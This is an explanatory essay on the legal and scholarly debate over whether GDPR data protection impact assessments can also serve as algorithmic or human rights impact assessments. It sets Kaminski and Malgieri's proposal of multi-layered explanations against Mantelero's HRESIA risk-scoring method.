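# The scholarly debate over using data protection impact assessments as algorithmic or human rights assessments

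## What a data protection impact assessment requires

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written study of the risks that a planned use of personal data poses to people and the measures an organisation will take against those risks. Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has required one before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. This requirement covers many AI systems, because software that ranks job applicants, prices loans or flags benefit claims uses data about identifiable people.

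Two other kinds of assessment are alternatives to the DPIA in this area. An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) examines how an automated decision system affects people, whether or not any law requires the assessment. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) examines the effects of a project or product on each relevant human right of the people affected. The HRIA comes from the field of business and human rights, and Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, traces the development from the UN's Guiding Principles in that field to the EU's AI Act.

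Scholars disagree on whether a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can also serve as an algorithmic or human rights assessment. Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri argue that it can develop into an algorithmic impact assessment. Alessandro Mantelero, a law scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, wants a broader assessment based on human rights. Other critics argue that the DPIA misses harms to groups and to society.

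Whether a DPIA can also serve as an algorithmic or human rights assessment determines how much work an organisation must do before using an AI system, and what kind. If it can, the data protection officer can lead the work and one document is enough. If it cannot, an organisation that completes a careful DPIA may still miss a harm it is about to cause and, in some cases, breach a second legal duty. Breaches of Article 35, the GDPR provision that governs DPIAs, also carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, reports that FC Barcelona was fined under Article 35 even though it had rated 14 of 17 risks as low.

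### Article 35 step by step

Article 35(1) places the duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must carry out the assessment before processing starts if the planned type of processing is likely to put the rights and freedoms of "natural persons" (human beings, as distinct from companies) at high risk. A business that buys an AI system is normally the controller for its own use of that system. It can draw on an assessment by the vendor but cannot use it in place of its own.

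Article 35(3) lists three cases in which a DPIA is always mandatory:

- a systematic and extensive evaluation of people's personal aspects, based on automated processing, on which the controller bases decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion, or of data on criminal convictions;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

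A credit-scoring model falls under automated evaluation. This is true even if a human signs off on each decision, because the wording is "based on" automated processing, whereas the GDPR's separate rule on automated decisions says "based solely on". Outside the three cases, controllers turn to the lists that national supervisory authorities publish and to the *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2017), usually cited as WP 248. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, wrote the guidelines. They set out nine warning signs, including scoring, large scale, vulnerable people, the combining of datasets and innovative technology. Processing that shows two of them will usually need a DPIA.

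The GDPR contains no formal definition of a DPIA. What it has is a minimum content, in Article 35(7), under the heading *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*. The document must contain "at least":

- (a) a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes;
- (b) an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- (c) an assessment of the risks that the processing poses to the rights and freedoms of data subjects, the identifiable people whom the data are about;
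- (d) the measures the controller plans against those risks, including safeguards and security.

The words "at least" make the list a minimum. A controller may, but does not have to, add a study of bias or of effects on a neighbourhood, and the assessment is still legally a DPIA.

Outsiders have a limited role in the process. The controller must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one. Under Article 35(9), it must also seek the views of data subjects or their representatives, but only "where appropriate" and without prejudice to commercial or public interests or to security. Under WP 248, a controller that decides against consultation should record why, and one that departs from the views it gathered should record its reasons. Neither Article 35(9) nor WP 248 gives the people consulted a veto.

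Article 35(11) requires the controller to check after launch that the processing still matches the assessment, where necessary and at least when the risk changes. An operator that retrains a model or moves it to a new population could therefore have to repeat the review several times, though the article sets no interval.

Article 36 requires controllers to consult the supervisory authority, the independent public body that enforces data protection law, about some high-risk processing. Read literally, it applies whenever processing would be high-risk without mitigating measures, which would cover nearly every DPIA. The recitals (the regulation's explanatory preamble) and WP 248 limit it to cases where the risk stays high despite the controller's planned measures. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice, can extend that by six, and can use its other powers, including a ban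 on the processing. But the controller itself judges whether the remaining risk is high. If it underrates the risk, it won't consult the authority, which will then see the DPIA only if it asks for it.

The GDPR does not require controllers to publish a data protection impact assessment, so the public may never see it. WP 248 only recommends that controllers consider releasing a summary or part of it.

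### Whose rights, and which rights

Much of the scholarly debate depends on a small mismatch within Article 35. The trigger in Article 35(1) is a risk to natural persons, which means anyone, but the risk assessment in Article 35(7)(c) covers the rights and freedoms of "data subjects referred to in paragraph 1".

Suppose a city plans its bus routes from mobile phone location data, and residents without phones lose their bus because they are missing from the data. The processing has harmed these residents, who are natural persons but not data subjects. On a narrow reading of point (c), the city can complete its risk assessment without considering them. On a broad reading, the reference to paragraph 1 extends the assessment to everyone that paragraph protects. Point (d) somewhat supports the broad reading, because it requires the measures to take account of the rights and legitimate interests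 of data subjects "and other persons concerned". But it also supports the narrow reading, since the drafters evidently could have mentioned other people in point (c) and did so only in point (d).

It is also unclear which rights the assessment must cover. Article 35(1) requires an assessment of the impact "on the protection of personal data", which a controller could read as covering only privacy and security, but the rest of the regulation supports a broader reading. Under Article 1(2), the regulation protects the fundamental rights and freedoms of natural persons, and "in particular" their right to data protection (*GDPR recitals and articles*, 2017). Recital 75 lists harms that processing can lead to, starting with discrimination and including identity theft, financial loss and "any other significant economic or social disadvantage". Recitals do not create duties, but courts use them to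 interpret the articles.

WP 248 takes a middle position, in which "rights and freedoms" primarily concerns data protection and privacy but may also involve other rights, such as free speech, freedom of movement and the prohibition of discrimination. The words "primarily" and "may" give controllers wide discretion. A lender that tests its scoring model for ethnic bias can claim to follow the guidelines, but so, probably, can one that devotes a single paragraph to discrimination and thirty pages to encryption. On the better reading, it seems, a DPIA should cover discrimination against data subjects. It is less clear that the law requires controllers to consider people outside the dataset, and the text offers even less on harm to a group as a group.

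### The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, added an assessment with a wider stated scope. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they start using a high-risk AI system. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, as distinct from the provider that supplies it.

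The duty to carry out a FRIA applies to public bodies and to private entities that provide public services, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as education, employment and access to benefits, but not critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Many other users of high-risk systems owe no FRIA, including ordinary private employers that screen CVs with AI. A DPIA will often be the only impact assessment the law requires of these employers, so how much a DPIA can cover still matters under the AI Act.

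A FRIA must describe the process in which the deployer will use the system, and for how long and how often. It must identify the categories of people and groups likely to be affected, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also cover human oversight and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint channels. Article 27 names groups, which Article 35 does not, and it does not require the people at risk to appear in the data. But its list includes no equivalent of the DPIA's test of necessity and proportionality.

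Reporting to the regulator also differs. With a narrow exemption, a deployer must send the results of every FRIA to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. Public authorities must also enter summaries of their FRIA and any DPIA in an EU database, most of which is public. Sanctions are less certain than under the GDPR. The AI Act does not list Article 27 among the infringements with fixed maximum fines, so the penalty for skipping a FRIA depends on national law.

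Under the original Article 27(4), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) was to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the obligations. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), replaced that sentence in July 2026. Now, where a DPIA already meets an Article 27 obligation, the deployer may cross-refer to its relevant sections or copy relevant parts into the FRIA. The older text could be read as making the FRIA merely a supplement to the DPIA, whereas the new text treats it as a document in its own right.

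The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a campaign group that supports FRIAs, writes in *AI Omnibus* that the negotiations might have led to DPIAs in effect replacing FRIAs. Mantelero has answered the related claim that the DPIA made FRIAs unnecessary from the start.

The Omnibus also postponed the FRIA duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The later date of 2 August 2028 concerns AI in regulated products, for which Article 27 requires no FRIA. Systems already on the market or in service before the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. On that wording, a bank could keep using an unmodified credit-scoring system from 2026 without ever having to carry out a FRIA. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The DPIA duty already applies to all of these organisations and has no such exemption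 for existing systems.

Official forms for both assessments are being prepared. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft FRIA template, which its AI Office wrote with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026), the draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), comes with an explanatory notice and is open for comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version.

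The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities, adopted its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) on 10 March and took comments until 9 June. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board opened consultation on template*, the form has space for the data protection officer's advice and, "where appropriate", the views of data subjects, as well as the description of the processing and the risk analysis. It ends with a formal decision, and one option is referral to the supervisory authority. In *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), the EDPB announced that every national authority would take steps to adopt the template after the consultation, either as its only form or as a model for national forms.

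Some practitioners have already merged the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) with the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* of DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, has users describe the project and the AI system once, then check separately whether the project needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA.

The Commission and the EDPB are still writing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. In June 2026, *A view from Brussels* (2026), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. A separate Digital Omnibus proposal would amend the GDPR and other digital laws, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* predicts that negotiations on that proposal will run well into 2027.

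## Kaminski and Malgieri's case for using the DPIA as an algorithmic impact assessment

Many organisations that run algorithms on personal data already have to carry out a DPIA. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2021) argue that these organisations should use it to explain the algorithm at several levels, to regulators and auditors as well as to the people it affects. Margot Kaminski is a law professor at the University of Colorado, and Gianclaudio Malgieri at Leiden University. When the article first appeared online, Kaminski and Malgieri (2020) described its subject as a DPIA "applied as an algorithmic impact assessment".

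The argument has four steps:

1. The GDPR governs algorithms in two ways. It gives rights to individuals, and it makes organisations manage the risks of a whole system under the eye of a regulator.
2. The DPIA links the two, because the work of assessing risk produces information that individuals need in order to use their rights.
3. The DPIA can therefore count as a "suitable safeguard" for individuals under Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.
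4. Controllers should use the DPIA they already owe to produce "multi-layered explanations" of their algorithms.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about what the law does. Step 4 is a recommendation.

### The debate over a right to explanation

When the GDPR took effect, legal scholars were arguing mostly about whether it gave individuals a right to have an algorithm's decision explained. The argument centred on Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must offer safeguards, including "at least" human intervention, a chance for the person to give their point of view and a way to contest the decision.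 An explanation is not on that list and appears only in recital 71, which is not binding.

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, concluded that these texts could not firmly establish a right to explanation, and doubted that such a right would help much. The people who effectively use their existing right to see their data are mainly journalists and insiders who know how the company organises it. An explanation often comes too late for the person who asked, and it won't reveal bias that may show up only across all of a system's users. Edwards and Veale called the risk a "transparency fallacy", in which the right gives an illusion of remedy while nothing improves. They had already argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to explanation was unlikely to be a complete remedy.

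The Court of Justice of the EU has since strengthened the individual's position. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) it held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) it held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The rulings settle some of the legal doubt but do not address the practical problems.

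Edwards and Veale saw more promise in measures that apply before launch and expected DPIAs to become the norm for algorithmic systems. But they called DPIAs "not a replacement for explanations", because a DPIA mainly helps a system's builders and regulators and does not directly help its users.

In *The Next Chapter in the GDPR's "Right to Explanation" Debate*, Casey (2018) argued that the authorities with power to investigate and fine would decide in practice what the right to explanation meant, and that these authorities were telling companies to carry out DPIAs. He therefore treated the DPIA as a documented form of explanation. He also noted that a company often has to do a preliminary DPIA to show that it doesn't need one. In *Rethinking Explainable Machines*, Casey, Farhangi and Vogl (2019) took up the same theme and connected the debate to the rise of algorithmic audits in companies.

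Casey's explanation is addressed largely to the regulator. Kaminski and Malgieri want the same process to serve the individual too.

### How the DPIA links rights and oversight

The two-part picture of the GDPR comes from Kaminski's earlier *Binary Governance* (2019). One part consists of individual rights, such as the rights to get information and to contest a decision. The other is what she calls collaborative governance, in which public authorities and private organisations share the work of regulation. The law sets a broad aim, such as controlling risks to people's rights. The organisation works out the measures and records them, because it knows its own software, and the authority can inspect the record and impose penalties.

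This arrangement is attractive because no legislature could write a suitable test for every fraud model or hiring tool, but the organisation may go easy on itself. Kaminski argues that individual rights can give the arrangement some legitimacy if the public and other stakeholders have no way to hold the organisation to account.

Kaminski and Malgieri's conference paper, *Multi-layered explanations from algorithmic impact assessments in the GDPR*, argues that the DPIA connects a company's internal handling of risk to the rights that outsiders can use against it. This seems right in practice. To assess the risks of a scoring system, a controller has to find out which data the system uses, how often it is wrong and whom its errors hurt. A controller that hasn't done this will struggle to give anyone a useful explanation of the system.

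The claim that a DPIA is a "suitable safeguard" under Article 22 is more open to doubt. The words "at least" allow a controller to add to the article's list of safeguards. The regulators' guidelines on automated decisions also support the claim. As Casey reports, they recommend repeated checks for bias, with the results fed back into the design, and they repeatedly mention the DPIA as a safeguard. But the affected person can use all the safeguards that Article 22 names, and cannot use a DPIA that stays in the controller's files. Such a DPIA can therefore supplement human review and the right to contest a decision, but cannot replace them.

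The claim also covers fewer systems than the recommendation, because Article 22 excludes partly automated decisions, which can require a DPIA. An employer whose managers seriously review each algorithmic ranking may fall outside Article 22 but still have to carry out a DPIA. Kaminski and Malgieri's advice to use the DPIA for explanations makes sense for that employer too, whether or not the DPIA is legally a safeguard.

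### The three layers in a benefits office

The conference paper names three layers of explanation: general information about the algorithm, explanations based on groups, and a legal justification of individual decisions.

In an invented example, a benefits office uses software to score 100,000 claims for fraud risk. It automatically suspends payment on the 2,000 highest-scoring claims until an investigator has checked them.

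At the system level, the office would explain what the score is for, which records feed into it, how the developers built and tested it, and that a high score stops payment. A supervisory authority or an auditor would need this in technical detail, and claimants would need a short version in plain language. For automated decisions under Article 22, the GDPR already requires some of this, namely "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the regulators' guidelines, as Casey sets them out, this will usually include the categories of data, their source, and how the controller builds the profile and uses it in the decision. The controller does not have to disclose the full algorithm.

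At the group level, the office would explain how the system treats different kinds of claimant. Suppose that 10,000 of the claimants have irregular earnings and that they account for 800 of the 2,000 suspensions. Investigators find fraud in 40 of those 800 cases and in 240 of the other 1,200. The office has then suspended 7.6% of irregular earners (760 of 10,000) without finding fraud, compared with about 1.1% of everyone else (960 of 90,000). An irregular earner who has done nothing wrong is about seven times as likely to lose payments temporarily. Claimants' organisations, equality bodies and the office's own managers could use that figure, which no single claimant could work out from her own file.

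At the individual level, the office would tell a claimant why it suspended her payments. It might say that her declared income varied over three months and did not match her tax record. But the third layer is a legal justification, so the office would have to do more than explain the decision by citing her high score or listing the factors behind it. It would have to name the rule that allows it to suspend payments and show that the facts of her case meet it.

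French law comes close to this layer for public bodies. Edwards and Veale describe the Digital Republic Act of 2016, which lets a person ask how far an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision about them, which data it used and, where appropriate, what weight each factor had in their case. Unlike Article 22, the French rule also covers systems that only support a human decision. *Déjà vu?*, a comparison of the two EU laws, explains that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a further right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

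Kaminski and Malgieri describe the process as circular. If the office changed the model after seeing the figures for irregular earners, the old explanations would be out of date. The office would have to assess the new model, recalculate the group figures and revise what it tells claimants.

### What the law requires and what they recommend

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a US think tank, gave the paper an award and summarised it for policymakers. According to FPF's *Award-Winning Papers*, the link between individual rights and systemic governance "mandates" multi-layered explanations. Kaminski and Malgieri are more careful in their abstract, where they "call" for controllers to use the DPIA "consciously" in this way and say that the idea both describes what the GDPR is attempting and fills gaps in it.

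The more careful version fits the law better. The benefits office must carry out a DPIA, and it must give claimants meaningful information if its suspensions fall under Article 22. The GDPR does not require that information to come from the DPIA. It also contains no general duty to tell irregular earners, as a group, how the system treats them. The recommendation therefore goes furthest beyond the law at the group layer, which is also the layer that addresses Edwards and Veale's point about bias that no individual can see.

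As a public body, the office in this example would probably rely on a law that authorises its automated suspensions. Article 22 would then require that law itself to lay down suitable safeguards, so whether the DPIA counts as one would depend heavily on what the national legislature wrote.

Kaminski and Malgieri accept that DPIAs have shortcomings. A post recorded by Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research, quotes what appears to be a passage from their article. According to the passage, the GDPR requires neither public input nor public disclosure, and the DPIA is a form of "monitored self-regulation". This matters for their proposal because the benefits office could calculate the figures for irregular earners, record them in its DPIA and never show them to anyone outside.

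The "monitored" half may be weak too. Edwards and Veale describe Europe's data protection authorities as badly underfunded and short of technical staff. Such an authority will have trouble checking whether a controller tested its model properly, even if it asks for the DPIA.

The article ends by calling for a Model Algorithmic Impact Assessment under the GDPR and offering some suggestions for it. FPF quotes its aim as a "whole web of explanations" that differ in breadth, depth and technical complexity. The rest of the argument implies that a useful model would have to make the controller prepare an explanation for each audience and revise it when the system changes. To overcome the shortcomings, it would also need a way to get the explanations to people outside the organization. A model that controllers adopt voluntarily can only encourage this.

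### Whether explaining a system amounts to assessing it

An organisation can explain a system well without considering which rights it affects. Suppose the benefits office does everything Kaminski and Malgieri recommend and publishes all three layers. The public would then know that innocent irregular earners are seven times as likely to lose payments, but the office would still not have decided whether that is acceptable. It may also not have considered how a month without money affects a family's housing or health, or whether the suspensions are compatible with the right to social assistance.

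*Assembling Accountability* (2023), a report by the US research institute Data & Society, values impact assessment because it combines an account of a system's potential and actual harms with a way to identify who is responsible for remedying them. An explanation can contribute to the account of harms, but it does not by itself make anyone responsible for a remedy. The report also warns against relying on self-assessment and narrow technical metrics. In *AI and Big Data*, Mantelero makes the more general complaint that some existing assessment models focus too closely on data processing.

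Kaminski and Malgieri's proposal answers part of this objection well, because it does not substitute explanation for assessment. The explanations come out of a DPIA, which must already assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms. According to FPF's summary, they want the DPIA to address discrimination, bias and unfairness. The benefits office would therefore have to assess the gap between irregular earners and other claimants and plan measures against it before explaining anything. The third layer adds some pressure too, because an office that has to justify each suspension in law may find that it can't.

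*The Data Protection Impact Assessment as a Tool to Enforce Non-Discriminatory AI* (Ivanova, 2020) proposes a specialised DPIA method that controllers can use to assess and prevent risks to the right to non-discrimination. The proposal suggests that the DPIA format can support serious work on a right other than privacy.

But multi-layered explanation offers a method for assessing only one right. A controller that wanted to assess the right to social assistance or to family life in the same depth would need other methods. The reply counters the charge that Kaminski and Malgieri confuse explaining with assessing, but it does not show that a DPIA, as controllers ordinarily carry it out, will cover every right that a system affects.

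### Their later work

Kaminski and Malgieri have both since moved towards the questions this objection raises. Malgieri (2021) argues that transparent and explainable algorithms are not enough and that automated decisions should also be "just". Under his proposal, controllers would have to produce a statement that defends their system as fair and lawful as well as describing how it works. They could derive this statement from an algorithmic impact assessment. The proposal develops the third layer of the earlier work.

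According to Leiden University's *New article* (2025), Malgieri has since worked with Cristiana Santos of Utrecht University to propose a structured method for judging how severe an impact on fundamental rights is. They examine the approaches and terms used under the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Multi-layered explanation gives the benefits office a way to describe the suspensions, and a method of this kind would add a way to judge how serious they are.

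Kaminski's later work is more critical of the regulatory model behind the DPIA. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, draw on her 2023 article *Regulating the Risks of AI*. They describe risk regulation as a managerial form of governance, with roots in EU data protection law, in which regulators use vague terms and leave much of the work to the organisations they regulate. They argue that this helps turn the participation of affected people into a soft intervention for managing a system's risks, even when some of those people would rather not have the system at all.

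The 2025 article overstates the GDPR's consultation duty at one point. It says that organisations must consult affected stakeholders as part of the impact assessment, but Article 35(9) requires this only "where appropriate". This loophole is a fair example of the vagueness that the paper criticises elsewhere.

They now propose a remedy that goes well beyond explanation. They call participation "necessary but not sufficient" and want the law to treat affected people as holders of rights, including forms of a group right to contest an AI system after its launch, with real consequences for its design or continued use. In the invented example, an association of irregular earners could challenge the whole scoring system without waiting for each member to appeal against a suspension. The GDPR offers a limited version of this. Edwards and Veale explain that Article 80 lets a person authorise an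 organisation to complain on their behalf, but leaves each member state to decide whether organisations may act without that authorisation.

Kaminski and Malgieri have added to their view more than they have retracted. The GDPR's impact assessment is still the first example they give in 2025 of a law that brings affected people into the governance of data and AI. But they have changed how much they expect a controller's own assessment to achieve without outside pressure. In the earlier article, the controller explains its system to the people affected, and the later article adds that those people can act together to change it.

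## Mantelero's case for a broader human rights, ethical and social assessment

Kaminski and Malgieri's proposal gives controllers little help with rights other than non-discrimination. In *Beyond Data*, Mantelero (2022) proposes a human rights, ethical and social impact assessment (HRESIA) that is meant to work for any human right. An organisation would first rate the risk that a planned AI system poses to each right it could affect. Experts would then consider, with the people affected, whether the system fits the community's values.

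Mantelero came to the idea of a broader assessment through data protection. In 2017 he was working on a model that added ethical and social questions to a privacy assessment, but its legal part still dealt mostly with data protection. At a UN workshop in Geneva in 2018, Joe Cannataci, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on Privacy, encouraged him to look at human rights more widely. *AI and Big Data* gave the first outline of the broader model that resulted.

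### What Mantelero finds wrong with the DPIA

Mantelero accepts that the GDPR recognises discrimination and social disadvantage as risks of data processing, but he argues that neither Article 35 nor the assessment models published by supervisory authorities adequately address them. In his view, the models concentrate on the processing itself, the division of tasks, data quality and data security, with too little analysis of which rights are at stake and how those rights differ. His examples are French, British and Spanish models, mostly from 2018, so his criticism may apply less well to the EDPB's 2026 template.

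He also argues that the principles of data protection law obscure the rights they protect. Authorities and courts usually reason from principles such as fairness, purpose limitation and data minimisation. Each protects a further interest, such as dignity or free expression, but the decisions often don't name it. When interests conflict, authorities and courts tend to declare something proportionate or disproportionate without showing how they weighed those interests. One of his examples is *Google Spain* (2014), in which the EU's Court of Justice let people have certain search results about them removed. The Court wrote of the interference with their rights that "it is clear that it cannot be justified by merely the economic interest" of the search engine. This reasoning gives developers little guidance on what to protect in their next product.

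Mantelero cites Kaminski and Malgieri as promoting the DPIA as a general-purpose methodology, which he treats as one of several attempts to extend data protection law to AI. He thinks the law is poorly suited to this because it still relies heavily on telling people what their data will be used for and asking for their consent, while AI often leads to uses that nobody foresaw when the data were collected. Even a clear notice is of little use to someone who can't understand the processing or has no realistic alternative to the service.

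This seems a good argument against relying on consent, but a weaker one against the DPIA, which puts the work of assessing risk on the controller, where Mantelero also wants it. He compares AI systems to cars, whose buyers do not have to check the safety themselves. He disagrees with Kaminski and Malgieri on the narrower question of whether an assessment that starts from data will ever give enough attention to other issues.

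### The evidence from supervisory authorities

Mantelero and Esposito (2021), in *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment (HRIA)*, analysed more than 700 decisions and documents from the data protection authorities of six countries to identify the rights that data-intensive systems had brought into question in practice. They conclude that human rights already underpin authorities' decisions on the use of data. Privacy and data protection were central. Mantelero reports that non-discrimination, transparency and participation also played a crucial role, along with dignity, physical integrity, identity, and freedom of choice, expression, education and movement.

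The finding supports his view that data protection language conceals other rights. If an authority is protecting freedom of movement when it writes about proportionality, controllers would benefit from an assessment that names that right. But the finding also supports Kaminski and Malgieri, because the authorities addressed all these rights through data protection law, and a DPIA that covered them by name would follow existing practice.

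The study does not measure how often DPIAs miss a right, because its material comes from data protection authorities, not from controllers' assessments. It also provides little evidence about AI systems that use no personal data, since problems with those would rarely reach these authorities.

### How HRESIA works

Mantelero puts the human rights layer first because human rights are binding. A system that violates them is unacceptable even if the community would have welcomed it.

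The assessor begins with a questionnaire about the product, the data it uses, the countries where people will use it, the rights it might affect and the groups that should have a say. The assessor then collects evidence and rates the risk to each right against the case law of courts, data protection authorities and equality bodies. Harm means an unlawful restriction of a right, whether or not anyone suffers material damage.

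Mantelero does not think a questionnaire can serve the same purpose in the ethical and social assessment, because there is no body of case law to compare the answers with. Instead, a committee of experts has to find out what the community values, partly by talking to the people affected. It considers whether they would accept the system and whether something else would solve the problem (what he calls the "substitution rate"). A town might reject predictive policing even if it is lawful. A city that wants AI video surveillance to prevent crime should ask whether the money would be better spent on social aid.

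In the invented benefits office, this layer would include considering whether to hire more investigators instead of letting software suspend payments. The DPIA's necessity test could also cover that option, but only in relation to the controller's own purposes. Under HRESIA, the people affected could challenge the purposes themselves.

HRESIA keeps much of the DPIA. Both start from people's rights, whereas social and ethical impact assessments usually weigh risks against benefits. Both take place before launch and have to be repeated when the system changes. Traditional human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) are often done after the fact and recommend corrections. They also tend to cover large projects in one place, such as a mine, and Mantelero considers them too large for most AI products.

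### The risk scores

For each right, the assessor rates four things from 1 (low) to 4 (very high). The scale has an even number of steps, so the assessor cannot settle on a middle one.

- Probability runs from an improbable harm to a highly likely one.
- Exposure runs from very few of the people identified as possibly affected to almost all of them.
- Gravity runs from minor interference with a right to serious or even irreversible interference.
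- Effort is how hard it would be to overcome the harm. It runs from an annoyance to something that people may never overcome, such as long-term illness or death.

Probability and exposure together give the likelihood:

| | Probability 1 | Probability 2 | Probability 3 | Probability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Exposure 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Exposure 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
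| Exposure 4 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 15 |

Gravity and effort together give the severity:

| | Gravity 1 | Gravity 2 | Gravity 3 | Gravity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Effort 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Effort 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Effort 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

These numbers do not follow a simple formula. For example, a highly likely harm to some people scores 9, while a possible harm to almost everyone scores 7. Mantelero allows assessors to adjust the likelihood table to the context, so the weighting also depends on their judgement.

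The scores then fall into four bands, from low to very high. In his worked example, likelihood scores of 1 and 2 count as low, 3 as medium and 12 as very high. For severity, 1 is low, while 3 and 5 are medium. A final table combines the likelihood and severity bands into an overall impact on that right.

Mantelero's method gives each right its own result and plots the results on a radial chart, so that the developer can see where to act first. A good result for one right does not make up for a bad result for another. He cites the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which contrasts this with carbon offsetting. A company can compensate for emissions in one place by cutting them in another, but it cannot offset a human rights violation with a benefit elsewhere, because human rights are indivisible and interrelated. Mantelero allows an average across all the rights but warns that it is imprecise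 because it treats them as equally important.

In HRESIA, the assessor may exclude a risk if the law requires the feature that causes it or recognises a competing interest that prevails. Mantelero criticises courts for leaving this kind of balancing unexplained. HRESIA at least records it in a separate column, where readers can find and dispute it.

### A talking doll

Mantelero tries out the scores on Hello Barbie, an internet-connected doll that Mattel has stopped selling. The doll recorded what children said, sent it to a cloud service and chose a reply from more than 8,000 scripted lines. He assesses the doll's impact on privacy and data protection, on freedom of thought, and on psychological and physical safety.

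Freedom of thought is the most interesting of these, because a study of the doll's data security would probably not cover it. One of the doll's lines was "It's so cool that you want to be a mom someday". Parents can look through a book before they give it to a child, but few will read 8,000 lines of dialogue. The doll could therefore pass on values the parents don't share and don't know about.

To reduce the risk, Mantelero suggests a more diverse writing team, a visual map of the doll's topics and values, and settings that let parents change the content. The script itself already limited the risk. He says it would be much higher if the doll generated its replies from web searches. The ratings before and after these measures are:

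| Freedom of thought | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Medium (2) | Low (1) |
| Exposure | Medium (2) | Medium (2) |
| Likelihood | Medium (score 3) | Low (score 2) |
| Gravity | Low (1) | Low (1) |
| Effort | Low (1) | Low (1) |
| Severity | Low (score 1) | Low (score 1) |
| Overall impact | Medium | Low |

The impact on privacy and data protection falls from high to medium. The impact on safety stays at medium, because someone could still hack the doll.

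The example shows that the method can handle a right that has little to do with data security, but not that this requires a separate assessment. The children were data subjects, so Mattel could have put the same table into a DPIA. Mantelero's method thus supplies something that Kaminski and Malgieri's proposal lacks, and a controller could use both.

The doll is also an easy test of the method, because Mantelero worked from public documents about a finished product and had to assume what parents and other groups would have said if Mattel had consulted them. He shows how the scoring works, but not whether a company using it during development would have spotted the problems in time.

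### Is it paternalistic?

Mantelero considers the objection that HRESIA is paternalistic because developers might drop a product on ethical or social grounds even though some users would have been happy with it. He replies that these users have less freedom of choice than the objection supposes, because they often can't understand the processing and may be tied to a service that everyone they know uses. He argues that "slightly paternalistic" protection can partly make up for this. He adds that HRESIA is a self-assessment tool, not a standard, that it gives affected people a voice, and that publishing the results helps users make informed choices.

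The point about lost freedom is convincing for a dominant social network, but less so for a doll that parents can choose not to buy. The point about self-assessment holds only while HRESIA is voluntary, and Mantelero expects the law to attach duties, risk thresholds and sanctions to human rights assessment. A regulator that could block a lawful product because experts found it socially unacceptable would have to answer the objection again. The objection would not arise in the same way for the human rights layer, since companies have no freedom to sell products that unlawfully restrict people's rights.

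### Can developers assess themselves?

Like the DPIA, HRESIA is a self-assessment, so a company in a hurry can underrate a risk to freedom of thought as easily as a risk to privacy. A controller that skips a required DPIA can be fined, but there is no such penalty for skipping an HRESIA unless a legislature adopts it.

Mantelero's main safeguard is to publish the assessment, with confidential material in an annex that only the supervisory authority may see, as the Council of Europe's 2017 guidelines on big data recommend. This goes further than the GDPR and would at least let outsiders compare the ratings with what they know of the product.

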